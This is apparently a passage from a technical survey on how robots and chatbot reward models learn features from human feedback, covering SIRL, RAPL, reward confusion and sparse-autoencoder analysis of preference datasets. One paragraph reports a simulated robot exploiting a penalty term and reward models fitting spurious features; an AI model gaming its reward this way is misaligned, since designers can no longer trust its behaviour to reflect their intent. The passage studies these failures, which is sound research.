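In SIRL, or *similarity-based implicit representation learning*, a person sees three robot trajectories and picks the two most similar. Someone who cares about the robot's distance from a laptop should find two paths similar if both stay far from it, even if one goes left and the other right. The person never has to name the feature. Bobu contrasts SIRL, which teaches features all at once, with feature traces, which teach one feature at a time.

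A network φ turns each trajectory into a short vector, and d is the squared distance between two vectors. If the person picks a and b and leaves out c, the loss is

L = max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0) + max(d(a, b) − d(b, c) + α, 0)

where α is a safety margin. Suppose each vector is a single number, α is 1, and the network puts a at 0, b at 2 and c at 1. The loss is then (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 1 + 1) = 8. Training pulls a and b together and pushes c away. With a at 0, b at 0.5 and c at 2, the loss is zero.

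The robot then freezes φ and trains a second network to turn the vectors into a reward, using ordinary comparisons of which trajectory is better. Only this second network has to change for a new person or task.

A representation trained only on comparisons can leave out features that matter later. Suppose someone wants the cup far from the laptop and close to the table, and cares about both equally. If one path keeps the cup farther from the laptop than another path does, but also farther from the table by the same amount, both paths have the same reward. A network trained only on this person's comparisons can give both paths the same vector, and that representation couldn't capture the preference of a second person who cares only about the laptop.

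Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in a small gridworld and on a simulated robot arm, where each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. Simulated people judged similarity by four features. They compared SIRL with a network that learned to compress trajectories without human input, networks trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons, and a network with random starting weights. They then measured how well a linear readout recovered the four features, and how well rewards learned from each representation predicted comparisons for 20 new preferences.

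With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With 100 answers on the arm, its rewards were no better than those learned from the random network. The random network also often beat the networks trained on comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the comparison-trained networks had learned features that merely correlated with the answers, which is a worse starting point than having no learned features.

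Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each for a robot arm with two relevant features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. The representation trained on all 1,000 answers predicted these features about twice as well as the random network. It also led to significantly better predictions of people's preferences, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, and some judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle.

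The representation worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. This is encouraging, but the researchers had described both features to everyone beforehand. A representation might transfer less well between people who have different features in mind.

### Tuning a vision encoder with rankings

SIRL's input already lists the positions of joints and objects. A robot with a camera usually starts from a pretrained encoder, which may represent far more than the task needs. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, introduce *representation-aligned preference-based learning*, or RAPL, to adapt such an encoder to a person's preferences:

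1. The person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst.
2. RAPL assumes that the middle video is more similar to the best than the worst one is.
3. It trains the encoder to make that ordering likely.
4. It rewards the robot for behavior that resembles an expert video, as the tuned encoder represents it.

The probability in the third step is

P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

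If the two distances are 1 and 3, P is 0.88.

Two videos can show the same behavior at different speeds, so comparing them frame by frame would be misleading. RAPL measures d with *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of the other. A frame may be split between several matches, and each match costs more the more the two frames' vectors differ. The same matching provides the reward for the robot's frame o at time t:

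r(o_t) = −Σ c(φ(o_t), φ(o′_t′)) · μ(t, t′)

The sum runs over the frames o′ of the expert video, c is the cost of a match, and μ is the share of the frame assigned to that match.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL started with a ResNet-18 encoder trained on ordinary photos and trained only a new final layer, which outputs 32 numbers. After 150 rankings from a simulated person, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward.

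None of the alternatives got much above 10%. Five of them used the same kind of reward with encoders trained without human feedback, including the same ResNet-18. Another learned a reward directly from the 150 rankings. The rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59 for RAPL, 0.38 for the direct method and −0.09 for the untuned ResNet-18.

RAPL still worked with fewer rankings, succeeding about 65% of the time with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the direct method's data to 300 rankings helped only slightly. However, RAPL also used 10 expert videos that the direct method didn't need. The policies received the objects' true positions, so the encoder affected only the reward.

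Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, moved to a physical robot and real rankings. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, put a fork gently into a bowl, and hold a bag of chips by its edges. For each task, RAPL learned from 20 rankings and then ranked 200 more examples automatically to retrain the robot's policy. The user judged 15 attempts, and the table gives the share that matched the user's preference:

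| Task | Before retraining | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct method, 20 rankings | Direct method, 60 rankings | Untuned encoder (MVP) | 100 rankings labeled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL's lead over hand labeling for the cup and chips means little. The saving in human effort is more convincing, because Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

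RAPL infers similarity from preferences, so its representation depends on one person's preferences for one task. A crushed bag and a dropped bag may both rank last for different reasons, and the rankings provide little training signal for the encoder to separate them. Tian and colleagues showed that a representation trained on videos of one robot arm also worked for another model of arm, but they didn't test whether it would work for a user with different preferences.

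### When comparisons teach the wrong feature

Most reward models learn their representation and reward together from comparisons, and can fit those comparisons using the wrong features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that an agent in the game CoinRun can confuse running right with getting the coin, because the coin is always on the right. The feeding robot described earlier, which moved its spoon behind a person's head, made a similar mistake.

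Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model lacks a feature. When its input included the food on the spoon, the robot fed the person successfully 97.3% of the time. Without that input, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The model had put too much weight on the features it did have, including some irrelevant to the task.

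Yet a robot that couldn't observe the food succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot didn't need this feature to act well, but the reward model needed it to learn what people wanted. In such cases, a designer might need the extra sensor only while training the reward model.

A feature can also be missing in practice even when the input contains everything needed to compute it. To scratch an itch, a simulated robot had to touch the right spot, move far enough from its last point of contact, and not press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all of this information, removed irrelevant inputs, supplied perfect labels, and tried more data and larger networks, but the robot still failed. Its performance improved drastically when they added one input indicating whether it had just completed a scratch.

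Errors in people's answers made the problem worse without making it easier to detect. Accuracy on test comparisons stayed as high with some kinds of simulated noise as with perfect answers, but the robot performed far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than others with 98.5%. Penalizing the robot for straying from the training data also made its behavior worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty.

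### Reading features out of preference data

Reward models used to train chatbots learn from large collections of comparisons between written responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding out what reward models learn from such a collection.

The method first converts both responses in each pair to vectors with a general text encoder and subtracts one vector from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each input with a few active features from a longer list, then learns to reconstruct these differences. The list has 32 features for each collection, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words from examples, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how each feature affects people's choices, after accounting for length.

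Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable* preferences, the ways paired responses differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. If both responses in every pair refuse a dangerous request, the data can't show whether people prefer refusals.

Across seven collections, these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. When people explained their choice between a pair in writing, at least one active feature matched the explanation for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

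Some of the preferences were undesirable. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%.

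Such a method can reveal a feature that a reward model lacks only if it examines more than the model's own activations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from those activations alone, so it can find only what the model already encodes.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that explains why a reward model prefers one response to another. They check each explanation by adding the proposed quality to the worse response and removing it from the better one. Their trained program's explanations passed both checks 38 to 48% of the time, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o. The explanations cover only what the model already rewards, but a designer who suspects that a feature is missing could use the same kind of edit to test for it. If adding the feature changes people's judgments but not the model's score, the model either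 lacks the feature or doesn't use it.

The method of Movva and colleagues uses people's choices and a separate encoder, so it could find a feature that affects those choices but not the reward model's scores. To confirm this, a designer would have to compare the two effects. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* makes a related comparison, using probes to estimate the feedback implicit in a trained model's activations and checking it against the feedback people gave.

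Even a separate encoder can miss features. Movva and colleagues removed math and coding questions because text encoders are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for simple patterns in a set of comparisons about following precise instructions. None of the 95 candidates was significant, which could mean that the comparisons contained no such pattern or that the search couldn't express it.

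### How much do pretrained encoders already contain?

One view is that large pretrained models already represent most of the distinctions people care about, so a few labels are enough to make use of them. *SparseRM* (2025) supports this with a small reward model built on features from the language model Gemma-2-9b-it. One of these features responds to remarks that something is wrong or untrue. According to the paper, a single added component can predict preferences accurately because the language model already has internal judgments of this kind.

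The other view is that people still have to specify which distinctions matter. Bobu argues that no dataset of human behavior can reflect every person, environment and task a robot will encounter, so robots should learn what matters from the people they work with.

RAPL provides evidence that an encoder can contain the relevant information but still need human rankings to select it. In simulation, RAPL trained only the final layer, so every distinction it used was already available in ResNet-18, yet the untuned ResNet-18 gave a useless reward. Selecting the information required little feedback, since 150 rankings were enough for a task with camera images, while SIRL needed more than 100 answers to learn anything useful about a robot arm from scratch. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

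Explicit guidance can further reduce the amount of feedback a robot needs. In *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, Zhang, Bansal and colleagues have an expert list the objects and relations that matter, such as whether the gripper is holding a ball. The robot uses the list to decide when to ask for feedback. In three simulated tasks, it performed about as well as a robot that received feedback at every step, with 1.6 to 8.4% as much feedback. A simulated person supplied the feedback, and the comparison doesn't count the expert's time.

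The evidence on how many features these methods can handle is limited. SIRL's tests had four features in simulation and two with people, and RAPL learned one task at a time. For text, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. But a rare feature has little effect on such an average, even if it matters a lot when it comes up.

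Rare features are the strongest reason to doubt that a few labels are enough. Suppose one video in a thousand shows an ambulance. If someone ranks 150 random sets of three videos, there is a 64% chance that none of the 450 videos shows one. In that case, even if the encoder represents ambulances perfectly, the rankings provide no training signal for using that information. As with matched pairs, someone has to add ambulance videos deliberately.

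Features seem to transfer between users better than weights do. SIRL's representation carried over to people who hadn't helped train it. In the text data, different groups often responded to the same feature in opposite ways. For example, jokes helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in the HH-RLHF dataset. Movva and colleagues therefore kept the features and learned personal weights. They estimated that 18% of people in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. Learning this one weight from up to 16 conversations per person improved predictions by up to 1.1%.

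Small repairs have done little damage to existing abilities in the tests researchers ran. Reversing 1,000 labels in the LMArena data didn't significantly change the reward model's accuracy outside safety. He et al. used their explanations to write training examples that reduced a reward model's biases and left its general ability to judge responses largely unchanged.

A repair can also remove distinctions that another user needs. In a harder version of the pushing task, the user cared about the objects' shapes, and RAPL had to ignore their colors. The next user might want the red objects pushed first. Keeping the original encoder would preserve the color information, but the robot would need new rankings to use it.

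If the encoder's frozen layers have lost the distinction, labels and instructions are not enough, and the designer has to retrain those layers, switch encoders or add a sensor.

### Which steps carry over to large networks

The methods for hand-written features follow a sequence from estimating the stakes to checking the repair. Researchers have tried some of these steps on large neural networks, but others appear to be untested:

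| Step | Evidence with learned representations |
|---|---|
| Estimate the harm from an omission | Apparently untried. Teaching risk requires the person's true weights and a linear description of what the agent misses |
| Notice a gap from low confidence (β) | Tested on robot arms with a few features, apparently not on large reward models |
| Find where the information is lost | Works in vision-language models, using probes and swapped vectors |
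| Map likely errors | Partly works. Failure alarms carry over to some new tasks but miss unfamiliar failures |
| Ask people which situations differ | Similarity questions work for small networks, and rankings work for physical robots |
| Name the features behind people's choices | Works for text, if the responses vary and the encoder represents the difference |
| Teach one new feature with traces | Tested on small networks whose inputs are positions and angles, apparently not on large encoders |
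| Add the feature to the reward | Possible for text, but with features that a designer has already written |
| Check the repair | Partly works. Edited responses test a suspected feature, but high accuracy on comparisons can hide a bad reward |

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds four hand-written features to the learned text vectors in its reward model: the response's length, whether it refuses, how toxic it is, and how closely it relates to the prompt. A designer chose these features in advance, so the example doesn't involve discovering a missing one.

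The least tested case is a feature that people care about but a large encoder doesn't represent. To test it, researchers would have to detect the gap from people's behavior, teach the feature, and show that the system now acts differently in situations it wasn't taught, without losing other abilities. Each method here covers some of these steps, and the most successful repairs mainly changed how a system used information it already had.
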